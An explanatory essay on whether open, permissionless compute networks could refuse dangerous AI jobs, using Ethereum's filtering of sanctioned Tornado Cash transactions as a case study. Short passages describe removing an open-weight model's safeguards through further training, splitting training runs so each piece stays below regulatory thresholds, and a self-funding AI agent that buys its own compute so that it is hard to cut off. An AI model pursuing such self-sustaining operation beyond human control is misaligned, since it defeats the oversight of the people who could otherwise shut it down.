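# Whether Permissionless Compute Networks Can Refuse Dangerous AI Workloads

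## What a permissionless compute network is and what refusing a job would mean

A permissionless compute network lets anyone supply or buy computing power without an operator's approval. The machines belong to many separate owners, from data centres with spare capacity to people with a gaming PC. Most of the work runs on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. A customer sends in a workload, pays for it, usually in cryptocurrency, and gets the result back. The workload may be a single query to a model, the customer's own code running on a rented machine, or a share of a training run. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) defines permissionless compute as compute that anyone can buy "without an account, a company, or a jurisdiction consenting".

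Existing permissionless compute networks are small. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) puts the revenue of one of the larger ones, Bittensor, at $43 million for the first quarter of 2026. Another, io.net, lists 327,000 devices, but only about 2,000 to 7,000 are active on a typical day. For comparison, Microsoft's AI cloud contract with a single Bitcoin-mining company, IREN, is worth $9.7 billion.

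Seeing how an ordinary cloud company turns away a dangerous job makes it easier to discuss whether an open network could do the same.

### How a cloud company refuses a job

A customer who wants to rent a cluster of GPUs from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for a week to run a language model must first open an account. This is the earliest point at which AWS can refuse the customer. Under its customer agreement, last updated in June 2026, AWS asks for a valid email address and a valid form of payment. These reveal little about who the customer is, although a payment card can usually be traced to a bank that has checked the customer's identity more thoroughly.

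The law now requires more for some customers. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies identify their foreign customers. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists that rule as not enacted as of a March 2025 copy. A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to give large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The department's export bureau, BIS (2026), says the rule aims to stop customers from getting around chip export limits by renting the chips remotely. To comply, a data centre has to know where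 its large customers and their parent companies have their headquarters.

AWS's acceptable use policy bans illegal and fraudulent activity, the encouragement of violence or terrorism, and any attack on the security of another computer system. The policy dates from 2021 and does not mention AI models, but a break-in violates the policy whether a person or a model carries it out.

Once the job is running, the company can monitor it, within limits. AWS promises not to look at customers' content except where it must to provide the service or obey the law, but it can still see bills and how hard the chips are working. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) concludes that with this sort of data, a cloud company could probably tell a large training run from large-scale inference (running a finished model for users), and could estimate how many calculations the job had used.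 The company could not tell which model the customer was running, or on what data, without opening the customer's code or files.

The last point at which a cloud company can refuse a job is the account. AWS can suspend a customer immediately, on notice, if it reasonably decides that the customer's use poses a security risk to anyone or could expose AWS to liability. It can end the contract at once to comply with a government request, and with 30 days' notice it can do so for any reason. Heim and colleagues rate account-level refusal as highly feasible and already in wide use, but found that refusing a particular model was not yet possible without seeing the customer's code or data. So a cloud company's power to refuse depends more on knowing whose job it is and owning the machine than on understanding the job. This lets the company respond to a complaint by looking up the account and stopping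 the job.

### The same job on an open network

On an open network, several parties share the work that one cloud company does alone. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) describes a design for AI inference in enough detail to follow a job from start to finish.

The customer names a model, a deadline and a maximum price, and sends the job to a gateway, the website or programming interface through which most customers reach a network. In Lin and Zhang's design, the gateway then matches the job to a machine by price, deadline and which machines already have the model loaded. *VeriLLM* (2025) instead uses a separate scheduler, which can split a large model across several groups of machines. A provider in a middle group receives only numbers from the group before it, never the customer's text. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal, replaces the scheduler with a marketplace.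 Providers list their GPUs and prices on a blockchain, customers bid, and programs on the blockchain allocate the machines and pay for them.

The provider owns the machine and runs the workload. In Lin and Zhang's network, an ordinary provider can read the prompts it receives. It also publishes a signed quote stating which models it will run, at what hours and at what price, so it can easily decline some kinds of work in advance.

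A verifier then checks the result. Providers have a motive to cheat, for instance by running a smaller and cheaper model than the one the customer paid for, and checking an answer costs about as much as computing it again. Lin and Zhang therefore check only a random sample, chosen after the provider has delivered. Payment waits for some days, seven in their worked example, and a provider whom the verifier catches loses everything still unpaid. Cheating does not pay as long as

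*p* × *d* × (*B* + *E*) ≥ *g*

where *p* is the chance that a verifier checks the job, *d* the chance that the check exposes a cheat, *B* the provider's deposit, *E* its unpaid earnings and *g* what it gains by cheating. A busy provider has a lot of unpaid earnings at stake, so *p* can be tiny. With Lin and Zhang's example figures, a provider that handles 2,000 jobs a day faces about 0.32 checks a day, or one job in roughly 6,300.

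The verifier matters for refusal because, of all the parties, it comes closest to inspecting jobs. However, it checks very few of them, and only after they have run. It also checks only whether the output matches the order, so a faithful answer to a request for malware would pass.

Closing an account also achieves little here, because customers and providers identify themselves with cryptographic keys and, as Lin and Zhang note, anyone can generate new ones. A customer banned by a gateway can come back a minute later under a new key, unless the gateway requires something harder to replace.

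In practice, many networks have not spread the roles this far. Lin and Zhang's live example, BeeNet, still has one operator, who runs the gateway and the checks and could refuse a job much as AWS does. They plan to hand over four powers one at a time: owning the machines, writing the records, judging the work and releasing the money. Refusing jobs is not one of the four, so that power would presumably stay with the gateways, and there would eventually be several of them.

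### Blockchains and smart contracts

Many of these networks use a blockchain for payment, and the closest precedent for refusal comes from a blockchain. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers maintain together, with no one in charge. A user adds to it by signing a transaction, a message that moves money or gives an instruction to a program. Transactions are added to the record in batches called blocks. On Ethereum, the most relevant blockchain here, computers called validators add the blocks. Validators put up a deposit, and every twelve seconds the software picks one of them at random to propose the next block while others vote on whether to accept it. Anyone can read the record.

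A smart contract is a program whose code is part of that record. Its author publishes it by sending a transaction, and anyone can then send instructions to its address for a fee. Every computer in the network runs the same code on each instruction and gets the same result.

Nobody can delete such a program by ordinary means. Thousands of computers hold copies of it, and their software accepts only changes that the blockchain's rules and the contract's own code allow. An author who wants to keep control has to build it in beforehand, typically as a key that lets its holder replace the code with a new version. If the author leaves that out or gives up the key, the contract is immutable. The author can still take down the website that most people use to reach the contract, but anyone who knows how can still use it directly through its address. To remove the contract, most of the network would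 have to change its software.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes censorship resistance as the most distinctive property of blockchains, meaning that in principle they remain available to users even when some validators are hostile. Ethereum's designers wanted this property, but it also makes it hard to get the network to refuse something.

### Three dangerous workloads

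The first example is an open-weight model without its safeguards. Developers of open-weight models publish the files that make up the model, and anyone may download and modify them. The developer usually trains the model to decline requests for help with tasks such as breaking into a power company's network or making a weapon. Someone else can remove these safeguards with further training and use the altered model for those tasks. The owner of a rented GPU can't tell this job from any other use of a language model without reading the prompts.

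A training run above a legal threshold need not be harmful. Some regulatory frameworks attach duties, such as reporting to a government, to runs that use more than a certain number of calculations. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) points out that this number is a rough proxy for how capable the model will be, and regulators use it to decide which runs to examine. A developer who wants to avoid attention can split the run among different companies so that each sees only a job below the threshold. On an open network, the run is split anyway because many owners each contribute a few machines.

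The third example is an AI agent that pays for its own operation. An agent is a model that acts on its own over many steps. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes one that earns money, receives it in a cryptocurrency wallet it controls, and spends it on inference, computing power and storage. It runs as long as its income covers its costs, and any copies it makes have their own wallets. Much of the technology already exists. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) covers x402, a payment standard that lets websites charge agents in stablecoins (cryptocurrencies pegged to an ordinary currency), and lists agents already used for trading and betting. Hu and Long add that an agent can buy its own inference today from services that accept cryptocurrency and don't require an account.

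It is less clear how worried to be about this last case. Wu reports that most agents with wallets operate under spending limits and a list of approved actions. Allen and colleagues count unstoppable agents among the dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency, but leave open which of these threats are realistic. The narrower concern here is that if such an agent did start causing harm, the usual remedy would be to cut off its computing power, and someone would have to be able to do that.

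### One refusal and everyone's refusal

Node-level refusal means one participant declines a job that others remain free to take. Network-level refusal means the network keeps the job from running anywhere on it. Even many node-level refusals generally do not produce network-level refusal, and some arithmetic from Ethereum shows why.

Suppose nine out of ten validators leave a certain transaction out of their blocks. The software picks proposers at random, so a willing validator comes up once every ten blocks on average, and the transaction goes through after about two minutes. If 99 in 100 refuse, it takes about twenty minutes. When a share *q* of validators refuses, the average wait is 1/(1 − *q*) blocks, which is finite unless every validator refuses. However, if a majority of validators also vote against any block that contains the transaction, those blocks drop out of the record and the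 refusal becomes network-level, but this is a much more drastic step than leaving a transaction out of one's own block.

A single willing provider with a suitable machine is enough to run a query, because compute providers do not vote on one another's jobs and the scheduler can offer a declined query to the next provider. Similarly, Kryś and colleagues write that when machines drop out of a training run on a peer-to-peer network, the remaining machines reorganise themselves, carry on and accept replacements. They also say that no training network had become fully decentralised as of 2025.

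One willing provider can answer a question about explosives but cannot train a large model alone. If most owners on a small network declined to take part in a training run, there might never be enough machines to run it. Node-level refusal should therefore work better against large training runs than against requests for dangerous information.

A refusal by AWS is also node-level, because the customer can try Google next. But a handful of companies own most of the large clusters, and a government can write to each of them. An open network may have thousands of providers, some of them anonymous, in dozens of countries.

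Ethereum has a public record of how people on an open network behave when a government tells them to refuse something. In August 2022 the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which keeps the country's sanctions lists, sanctioned Tornado Cash, an Ethereum program that hides where money came from. Some of the people who ran Ethereum's infrastructure began to leave out Tornado Cash transactions, and others carried on as before. Every block is public, so researchers could count how many blocks carried the sanctioned transactions, who had produced them and how long the transactions had to wait. Nobody could make the same count on a compute network like Lin and Zhang's, because its public record holds receipts and payments but no prompts or outputs.

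## 2022: sanctions reach Ethereum, and relays begin to refuse

Ethereum's public record lists every payment an address has made or received. Nadler and Schär (2023), in *Tornado Cash and Blockchain Privacy*, point out that users' only protection is that an address is a pseudonym. Anyone who learns whose address it is can read the owner's whole payment history. Tornado Cash, launched in 2019, is a mixer, a tool that pools many people's money to break the trail of payments.

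### How Tornado Cash works

*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, gives the example of Charlie, who wants to chip in for a surprise party. The guest of honour knows Charlie's wallet address and would see the payment, so Charlie sends it through Tornado Cash.

To make the deposit, Charlie's wallet picks two secret random numbers, *n* and *s*, and computes a fingerprint of them:

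*C* = hash(*n*, *s*)

Computing *C* from *n* and *s* is easy, but recovering *n* and *s* from *C* is practically impossible. Charlie sends exactly 1 ETH (Ethereum's own currency) to the contract along with *C*, and the contract adds *C* to a public list of deposits. Charlie keeps *n* and *s*, which work like a claim ticket. Other people deposit the same amount in the same way. Each pool accepts only one amount (0.1, 1, 10 or 100 ETH), because an observer could easily match an unusual deposit, such as 3.7 ETH, to a withdrawal of the same amount.

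Charlie later withdraws 1 ETH to a new address. To do this, he sends the contract a zero-knowledge proof that he knows the two numbers, *n* and *s*, behind one of the deposits, without revealing which one. If he sent the numbers themselves, anyone could compute the fingerprint and find his deposit on the list, as the blogger krishang explains in a technical manual. He also sends a hash of *n* alone, which the contract stores so that it can reject any second withdrawal that uses the same hash.

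A new address has no ETH to pay the transaction fee, so Tornado Cash lets a third party submit the withdrawal and keep part of the money as payment.

Charlie's privacy depends on how many other people use the pool. If it holds 1,000 deposits from different people, an observer has a one in a thousand chance of guessing which one he is withdrawing. If his is the only deposit, he has no privacy. Anything that scares users away therefore reduces privacy for those who stay, even if every transaction still goes through.

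The developers made the contracts immutable in 2020, so they can't pause the pools or block a particular depositor.

### What OFAC did

On 8 August 2022, OFAC added Tornado Cash to its main sanctions list. It acted under Executive Order 13694, which covers material support for cyberattacks from abroad that seriously threaten US security or the economy. The U.S. Treasury (2022) said that Tornado Cash had laundered more than $7 billion since 2019. That included over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean state hacking group already under sanctions, and at least $7.8 million from a theft six days before the announcement. Brian Nelson, the official in charge of sanctions policy, said Tornado Cash had "repeatedly failed to impose effective controls" against money laundering, though by then nobody could add such controls to the pools.

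The $7 billion probably includes a lot of legitimate money. Cambridge Judge Business School cites an estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that about 70% of the volume before the sanctions was not illicit.

The sanctions froze any Tornado Cash property in American hands and barred US persons from dealing with it, including by providing "funds, goods, or services" for its benefit. OFAC had sanctioned one mixer before, Blender.io, in May 2022, but its operators held customers' money. *Blockchain Censorship* (Wahrstätter, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) found that the May sanctions ended Blender.io's service. With Tornado Cash, OFAC listed the addresses of smart contracts for the first time, and some of those contracts had no administrator.

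An American who deposited money in a pool was now clearly breaking the rules, but it was much less clear whether an American who put a stranger's Tornado Cash transaction into a block was providing a service to Tornado Cash. Wahrstätter and colleagues call the question debatable. Brownworth and colleagues note that on a broad enough reading, accepting a block that contains Tornado Cash transactions could count as dealing with Tornado Cash, even for the thousands of computers that only store Ethereum's record. Six users sued the Treasury within about a month, but the companies running Ethereum's infrastructure had to decide what to do well before any court ruled.

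### The first refusals

The first companies to refuse were those that connect ordinary users to the blockchain. The Tornado Cash website reached Ethereum through Infura, a company that runs Ethereum computers and passes on requests from other people's applications. Infura and its competitor Alchemy cut the website off the day after the sanctions, according to The Block's *Infura and Alchemy are now blocking access to Tornado Cash*. A lawyer for ConsenSys, which owns Infura, said the company had to do this because it is based in the US. The project's website, email and account on the code-hosting site GitHub went offline.

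Other companies followed. Centre, the consortium behind the stablecoin USDC, froze 75,000 USDC in 38 wallets (Haig, *More Than Half of Ethereum Network is Excluding U.S.-Sanctioned Wallets*). It could do this because it had written the power to block addresses into the USDC contract. Aave, Uniswap, dYdX and Balancer, which run popular trading and lending applications, blocked the sanctioned addresses from their main websites. Tether, which issues a rival stablecoin, declined to freeze the addresses and said that doing so could be "reckless" (Schwartz, 2022, *Tether ignores Treasury's sanction of Tornado Cash*).

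None of this changed the Tornado Cash pools, and people who could send commands to Ethereum directly went on using them, but most people stopped. Wahrstätter and colleagues found that deposits and withdrawals fell 90%, from 16,347 in July 2022 to 1,630 in October. They consider the loss of the website a reasonable explanation, since many users would not have known how to reach the contracts without it. Fear of prosecution must also have played a part, and the counts don't show how much each contributed.

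Ethermine was the next to refuse, and it made blocks itself. Until September 2022, Ethereum relied on mining, in which computers race to solve a puzzle and the winner adds the next block. Most miners joined pools to share the rewards, and each pool's operator chose the transactions for everyone in it. Ethermine was the largest pool, with 22% of the network's mining power. It stopped processing Tornado Cash transactions around 11 August without announcing it, according to Forkast.

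Before the sanctions, about 608 blocks a day contained a Tornado Cash deposit or withdrawal, and Ethermine made 203 of them (33.4%). Afterwards it made about 21 a day, some of them probably in the few days before it stopped including these transactions. The refusal probably reduced Ethermine's count by only 50 to 80 a day, because fewer people were using Tornado Cash. The other large miners also made 50% to 65% fewer such blocks, and the same fall would have left Ethermine making 71 to 101 a day. Wahrstätter and colleagues' figure for the loss, about 200 blocks a day, includes the effect of this lower use.

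Even that overstates the effect on users, because none of the other large miners stopped completely. When 22% of mining power refuses a transaction, its average wait rises only from one block to about 1.3.

### From mining to staking

On 15 September 2022, 38 days after the sanctions, Ethereum replaced miners with validators in an upgrade called the Merge. More than 400,000 validators had each deposited 32 ETH. Fred and sui414's *Merge Anniversary*, a review of the first year by the research and development company Flashbots, describes the change as a move from a handful of mining pools to thousands of stakers around the world. The number of validators somewhat exaggerates how widely control was spread, since one company can run thousands of them. The exchange Coinbase alone proposed about an eighth of all blocks between the Merge and February 2024. Still, no single operator seemed likely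 to have as much say over transactions as Ethermine had.

In practice, refusal became more concentrated after the Merge, because most validators soon stopped choosing their own transactions.

The reason was that whoever decides the order of transactions in a block can profit from it. For example, if someone is about to buy enough of a token to push up its price, a trader can buy just before them and sell just after. The profit available from choosing and ordering transactions is called maximal extractable value, or MEV. Finding it takes fast software and skilled traders, so large validators would have earned much more than someone running a single validator at home.

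About a year before the Merge, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin had proposed splitting the job in two, an idea known as proposer-builder separation. Specialist builders would compete to put together the most profitable block, and the validator whose turn it was would pick the best offer. Ethereum's rules did not include this in 2022, so Flashbots wrote MEV-Boost, a free, optional program that let validators do it anyway.

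With MEV-Boost, a transaction goes through the following steps:

1. The user signs the transaction and sends it to the mempool, a public waiting area, or privately to a builder.
2. Builders choose transactions, arrange them for profit and offer the validator a payment for using their block.
3. Each builder sends its block to one or more relays. The relay checks that the block is valid, and passes on only a short summary and the size of the payment.
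4. The validator's software takes the highest offer from the relays it is connected to. The validator signs the summary without seeing the transactions.
5. The relay releases the full block, and the other validators vote on it.

The validator signs the block without seeing its transactions, because it could otherwise copy the builder's trades and keep the profit. After signing, it can't swap in a block of its own without losing part of its deposit. But a validator that signs this way can't tell whether a transaction is missing, and can't add one.

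A builder could therefore leave a Tornado Cash transaction out of its block, or a relay could reject any block that contained one. A builder that wanted to sell blocks through a filtering relay had to leave those transactions out.

### Why a few relays mattered so much

On 17 August, about a month before the Merge, Flashbots confirmed that its relay would filter out sanctioned addresses. It published the relay's code the next day so that others could run their own. *Flashbots Transparency Report* (Fred, 2022) attributes the early release to legal requirements for relay operators in their home countries.

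Seven relays were running at the Merge, but in October one of them, the Flashbots relay, carried 84% of MEV-Boost blocks, or 42% of all blocks on Ethereum. This was partly because Flashbots had written MEV-Boost, although it says it chose not to make its own relay the default. Its relay was also the only one at the Merge that accepted blocks from any builder. The first unfiltered relay to do the same, Relayooor, didn't start until 26 October. There was little money in competing, either. Haig quotes a software engineer, Julian Villella, who doubted that builders would pay to use a relay while Flashbots offered one for free.

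Validators had a strong reason to use MEV-Boost. Flashbots' estimates of how much it increased their earnings ranged from 135% in September to almost 300% in October. About half of validators were using it within a month of the Merge, and 90% within two months. By then, according to Flashbots, 85% of all validators had connected to its relay.

A validator could connect to several relays at once, but adding an unfiltered one did little to keep it from signing filtered blocks. The software took the highest offer from any relay, and a filtering builder could still make that offer because it gave up only the fees from a few Tornado Cash transactions. To be sure of avoiding filtered blocks, a validator had to disconnect from the filtering relays or build its own blocks, and either could reduce its income. Some did so on principle. One told Haig's readers on Twitter that giving up Flashbots was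 less profitable, "But we need to make a stand."

So a handful of companies decided which transactions to refuse for hundreds of thousands of validators, many of whom had only wanted to earn more. This was still node-level refusal, since any validator could stop using the relays. Flashbots had no special authority under Ethereum's rules. It had influence because it offered validators the most money. A gateway that brings compute providers most of their paying customers could similarly influence which workloads they run.

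People inside Flashbots disagreed about the filtering. Co-founder Stephane Gosselin left over the issue. Flashbots' strategy lead, who goes by Hasu, blamed others for not building a neutral relay and called this a "failure of the Ethereum ecosystem".

### Counting compliant blocks

Relays publish which blocks they deliver, so anyone could track the share of Ethereum blocks that were compliant, meaning delivered by a relay that says it filters. Labrys, a software company, built a website called MEV Watch to do this. The compliant share rose quickly.

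In September 2022, roughly a quarter of Ethereum blocks complied with US sanctions. The Block's *At least 23% of Ethereum blocks are complying with US sanctions* puts the Flashbots relay's share alone at 23%. On 14 October, the total for the previous 24 hours reached 51% (CoinDesk, *Censored Ethereum Blocks Hit the 51% Threshold Over the Past 24 Hours*, 2022), and later that month it was 63% (The Block, *63% of Ethereum transaction blocks are now OFAC-compliant*). It peaked at 79% on 21 November, by Fred and sui414's count, and fell to 17% by the following April.

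The proportion of compliant blocks rose mostly because more validators installed MEV-Boost, not because more of Ethereum was deciding to obey the sanctions. Filtering relays' share of MEV-Boost blocks barely changed. BeInCrypto reports an estimate of 86% from soon after the Merge. On 14 October, 57% of all blocks came through MEV-Boost and 51% of all blocks were compliant, so filtering relays supplied about 89% of MEV-Boost blocks. In late November, about 90% of blocks came through MEV-Boost and 79% were compliant, which puts the filtering relays' share at about 88%.

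The figure also depends on what relay operators say about themselves. MEV Watch classifies each relay by hand, using public statements and a list kept by the staking community, and does not check the contents of the blocks. In September, the Ethereum researcher Toni Wahrstätter checked them. None of the 19,436 blocks from the Flashbots relay contained a Tornado Cash transaction, but three relays that also said they complied, Blocknative, Eden and bloXroute Regulated, were still letting some through. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, also found that platforms claiming to comply did not do so strictly. The figure could also miss some censorship, because a validator that built its own blocks could leave out Tornado Cash transactions without being counted.

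A relay's policy can also change. In October 2022, bloXroute's chief executive, Uri Klarman, recommended its Max Profit relay to validators who wanted to avoid filtering, but MEV Watch now lists it as a filtering relay. MEV Watch's current percentages aren't directly comparable with those from 2022, because the current ones leave out blocks that validators build themselves, while the 2022 figures were shares of all blocks.

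The biggest limitation is that filtering may not have excluded any transaction from a compliant block. Ethereum produces about 7,200 blocks a day, and in October 2022 there were only about 53 Tornado Cash deposits and withdrawals a day. Most compliant blocks would have been the same without a filter, because no Tornado Cash transaction was waiting. Fred and sui414 also make this point, and although Flashbots had an interest in playing down the filtering, these numbers support their point.

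A compliant block delayed the transactions it excluded but did not stop them. If 79% of blocks exclude a transaction and the rest accept it, it waits 4.8 blocks on average, or a little under a minute, and the delays that researchers later measured were shorter. Martin Köppelmann, a co-founder of the Ethereum company Gnosis, warned that the validators behind the compliant blocks now had the majority needed to vote Tornado Cash out of the record entirely. Those validators continued to vote for other validators' blocks as usual.

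## 2023 to 2025: what the compliance studies measured

Once relays were filtering, a Tornado Cash transaction had to wait for a block from someone willing to include it. If a share *q* of blocks refuses it, each independently of the last, the chance of waiting more than *n* blocks is *q*ⁿ, because all *n* of them must have refused. Adding up these chances from *n* = 0 gives the average wait of 1/(1 − *q*) blocks. With a block every 12 seconds, the waits are as follows:

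| Share of blocks refusing | Average wait | Chance of waiting more than 20 blocks (4 minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 blocks, or 24 seconds | about 1 in a million |
| 80% | 5 blocks, or 60 seconds | about 1% |
| 90% | 10 blocks, or 2 minutes | 12% |
| 99% | 100 blocks, or 20 minutes | 82% |

Going from 50% to 80% refusal adds 36 seconds to the average wait, and going from 80% to 99% adds another 19 minutes. When the compliant share had fallen from its peak to about 70%, Blockworks' *Ethereum Reverses Post-Merge Censorship Trend* said that anything below about 99% left Ethereum free of censorship. Nothing special happens at 99%, though, and how much delay a user can bear depends on the transaction. Tornado Cash users benefit from waiting between deposit and withdrawal anyway, because other people's deposits in the meantime help hide theirs. Even a minute may be too long for someone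 trying to buy a token before its price moves.

Wahrstätter and colleagues call it strict censorship when someone keeps a transaction out of the record altogether, and weak censorship when someone deliberately makes it miss the next possible block. Researchers measured weak censorship on Ethereum, but network-level refusal would be strict censorship.

### The delays

To measure the delays, Wahrstätter and colleagues used a computer in Europe to log 316.5 million transactions broadcast over Ethereum's network from April to November 2022. They compared the time each transaction first appeared with the timestamp of the block that included it. As a control, they used ordinary transactions that went into the same blocks as the Tornado Cash transactions and paid a similar price.

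In November 2022, Tornado Cash transactions waited 29.3 seconds on average, compared with 8.7 seconds for ordinary ones. Refusals added about 20 seconds, or 1.7 blocks, which is the delay the formula gives if about 63% of blocks excluded Tornado Cash transactions. The compliant share of blocks peaked at 79% that month, a level that should have added about 45 seconds. The actual delay was shorter partly because the share was lower earlier in the month, and probably also because some filters let through transactions they were meant to block.

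The 85% delay reported in the paper's abstract is the rise in Tornado Cash's own average wait, from 15.8 seconds in August to 29.3 in November. Ethereum switched from mining to validators (the Merge) between those months, so the sanctions may not account for all of the rise. In November, the wait was more than three times as long as for ordinary transactions. Yang and colleagues found a smaller gap of 68% for the first couple of months after the Merge, and in both studies the refusals delayed users by only seconds.

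### Leaks in the filters

*Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (Heimbach, Ferreira Torres and colleagues, 2023) checked all 1.4 million blocks from the Merge to the end of March 2023 for transfers of ETH or a major token to or from an address on OFAC's list. All four relays that had promised to filter out such transfers let some through.

The Flashbots relay had the lowest rate, with sanctioned transfers in 0.21% of its blocks. The rate was 0.32% for Eden, 0.82% for bloXroute Regulated and 1.81% for Blocknative. Blocknative's rate was slightly above the 1.71% for all MEV-Boost blocks, even though it built all of its blocks itself. Manifold, which had not promised to exclude sanctioned transfers, had them in 14.4% of its blocks.

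The largest leaks followed changes to OFAC's sanctions list. OFAC added Ethereum addresses on 8 November 2022, and Flashbots updated its filter two days later. OFAC changed the list again on 1 February 2023, and Flashbots had not added those changes by 1 May. This was an easy case for a filter, since OFAC published the exact addresses and the relays could read every transaction. A compute provider trying to recognise a dangerous workload would have neither advantage.

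Heimbach and colleagues also found that validators who built their own blocks were about twice as likely to include a sanctioned transfer as those who used MEV-Boost. Ethereum's designers had hoped for the opposite, reasoning that a validator who can't see inside a block can't be pressured over its contents. In practice, the pressure fell on relays and builders, who can see the contents.

### The compliant share after 2022

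The compliant share fell for much of 2023, reaching 27% in The Block's *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%*. The main reason was competition between relays. On a developers' call before the Merge, Mamy André-Ratsimbazafy had predicted that censoring would "fall flat on its face" once any open relay existed, because he expected relays that accept everything to pay validators the most, according to Blockworks' *Is Ethereum Censorship a Concern Post-Merge?*. Two open relays, Ultra Sound and Agnostic, grew quickly, and over 60% of validators were using open relays by the time the compliant share reached 27%, according to The Block. The Flashbots relay's share of all blocks fell from more than half around the turn of the year to 23% by the end of March.

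Estimates of how far the share had fallen by spring 2023 vary widely. Heimbach and colleagues put the share at just over 45% of MEV-Boost blocks at the end of March, while Flashbots' review put it at 17% for April. Both show a decline, but they probably differ in which relays they counted as compliant and how they treated blocks that several relays delivered.

The share then rose again, reaching nearly 50% in early 2024, according to Protos' *High number of Ethereum blocks censoring US sanctioned users*. One relay's change of policy explains part of the rise. Boss and Bodó (2025) note in *Censorship-Resistance and Compliance Behavior in the Ethereum Consensus Mechanism* that bloXroute's Max Profit relay, which had delivered about 18% of blocks since the Merge, started filtering in December 2023.

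By then MEV Watch was also missing many refusals, because most large builders had begun to filter transactions, and it did not count their blocks as compliant if they went through an unfiltered relay. Crypto.news reports a finding by Toni Wahrstätter that five of the six largest builders were leaving out sanctioned transactions.

Wahrstätter and colleagues avoid this problem by looking at what the blocks contain. Between the Merge and February 2024, 1.89% of blocks contained a Tornado Cash deposit or withdrawal, so anyone who treated these transactions like any others should have had them in about 1.89% of their blocks. Of the 1.34 million blocks the Flashbots relay delivered, about 25,400 should have contained a Tornado Cash transaction, but only 1,338 did. By this test, four of the eleven relays and the four largest builders were censoring. The researchers conclude that at least 56% of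 blocks came from censoring participants as of February 2024. An earlier version of the paper, Wahrstätter (2023), put the figure at 46% over a two-month period.

The sample has so many blocks that the test also detects small differences. It classes the validators run by the exchange Binance as censoring, but 1.3% of their blocks contained Tornado Cash transactions, about 70% of the normal rate. Only 0.2% of blocks from the crypto lender Celsius did, which looks much more like a policy of excluding them. Counting every block from both companies as refusing Tornado Cash transactions would overstate the refusal.

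OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025. According to MEV Watch, filtering relays account for about 16% of relay-delivered blocks in 2026, and nearly all of those come from bloXroute Regulated.

| When | Compliant share | What it is a share of | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2022 | 79% | all blocks | Fred and sui414 |
| End of March 2023 | just over 45% | MEV-Boost blocks | Heimbach and colleagues |
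| Later in 2023 | 27% | blocks, daily rate | The Block |
| Early 2024 | nearly 50% | blocks | Protos |
| 2026 | about 16% | relay deliveries | MEV Watch |

The latest figure is little evidence about Tornado Cash, which is no longer on OFAC's list. Tornado Cash accounted for 90 of the list's 132 Ethereum addresses when Wahrstätter and colleagues counted them, so most of what the filters originally caught is now legal to include. Relays that still filter can use the rest of the list.

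Builders also leave out transactions that have nothing to do with sanctions. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (2026) reports that in September 2025 an average of 8.3 transactions per block were left out even though their tips were large enough for inclusion. That count covers omissions for any reason, so it isn't comparable with the compliant share.

### Who went on including the transactions

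Brownworth and colleagues followed 12 of the largest builders, who together made about 79% of blocks, from the Merge to December 2023. The share of blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions generally rose, whereas it should have fallen if builders as a group had been excluding them.

On 17 August 2023 a US court upheld the sanctions on Tornado Cash, and by the end of the month builders responsible for 89% of blocks had begun leaving out Tornado Cash transactions. From then until December, nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that the 12 builders included were in blocks made by one of them, Titan. Titan had made 10.6% of Ethereum's blocks since it started in February. Titan and a second builder, Faith, made over half of the blocks that contained Tornado Cash transactions.

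Adjusting for the upward trend, the study finds that the share of blocks with a Tornado Cash transaction fell by only 0.18 percentage points after the ruling, which is barely statistically significant. Excluding blocks built by Titan and Faith, the share fell by 0.79 points, from roughly 1.15%. So most large builders refused the transactions, which mostly moved to builders that still included them.

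Brownworth and colleagues take this as evidence that builders cooperate once the law is clearer. That is plausible, since several builders changed at about the same time. But US prosecutors charged two of Tornado Cash's developers six days after the ruling, so the timing can't show how much of the change came from a clearer law and how much from fear of prosecution.

They also call Ethereum's resistance to censorship fragile, because it had come to depend so heavily on one builder. The formula suggests it was less fragile than that. If Titan's 10.6% of blocks had been the only ones open to Tornado Cash, the average wait would have been just under two minutes. If Titan had refused too, validators who build their own blocks could still have included the transactions. *Expanding Mempool Perspectives*, a 2025 post on Ethereum's research forum, says these validators make up about 8% to 10% of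 the network and finds that they included more Tornado Cash transactions over the previous year than all but one of the specialist builders. With only their blocks available, the average wait would have been two to two and a half minutes.

Brownworth and colleagues conclude that the builders who kept including Tornado Cash transactions did so for philosophical reasons, not for money. They compared the fees in 2.6 million blocks and found that blocks with these transactions earned 15% to 23% less than blocks without them. The gap remained when they compared blocks from the same builder.

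The fee data rule out the explanation that Tornado Cash users were paying builders a large premium, but builders may still have had a smaller financial motive. According to *Expanding Mempool Perspectives*, small builders let Tornado Cash transactions accumulate and then included them in one batch, because the combined fees helped them outbid larger rivals. A few extra fees are most likely to decide the auction when there is little else to earn, so a builder could include these transactions for the money and still earn less than average on those blocks.

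Boss and Bodó found that the average "gas" for transactions involving sanctioned addresses rose from about 50,000 in the ten days before a listing to 471,000 in the ten days after. They suggest that users may have been paying more to have their transactions included. But gas is Ethereum's unit of computation, and the figures appear to measure how much computation a transaction needed or allowed for, not the price offered per unit. A plain transfer uses 21,000 units, while a Tornado Cash withdrawal uses many times that because the contract has to check a proof. A shift from plain transfers to Tornado Cash withdrawals could produce the whole increase without anyone offering a higher price, so the finding need not contradict the fee result.

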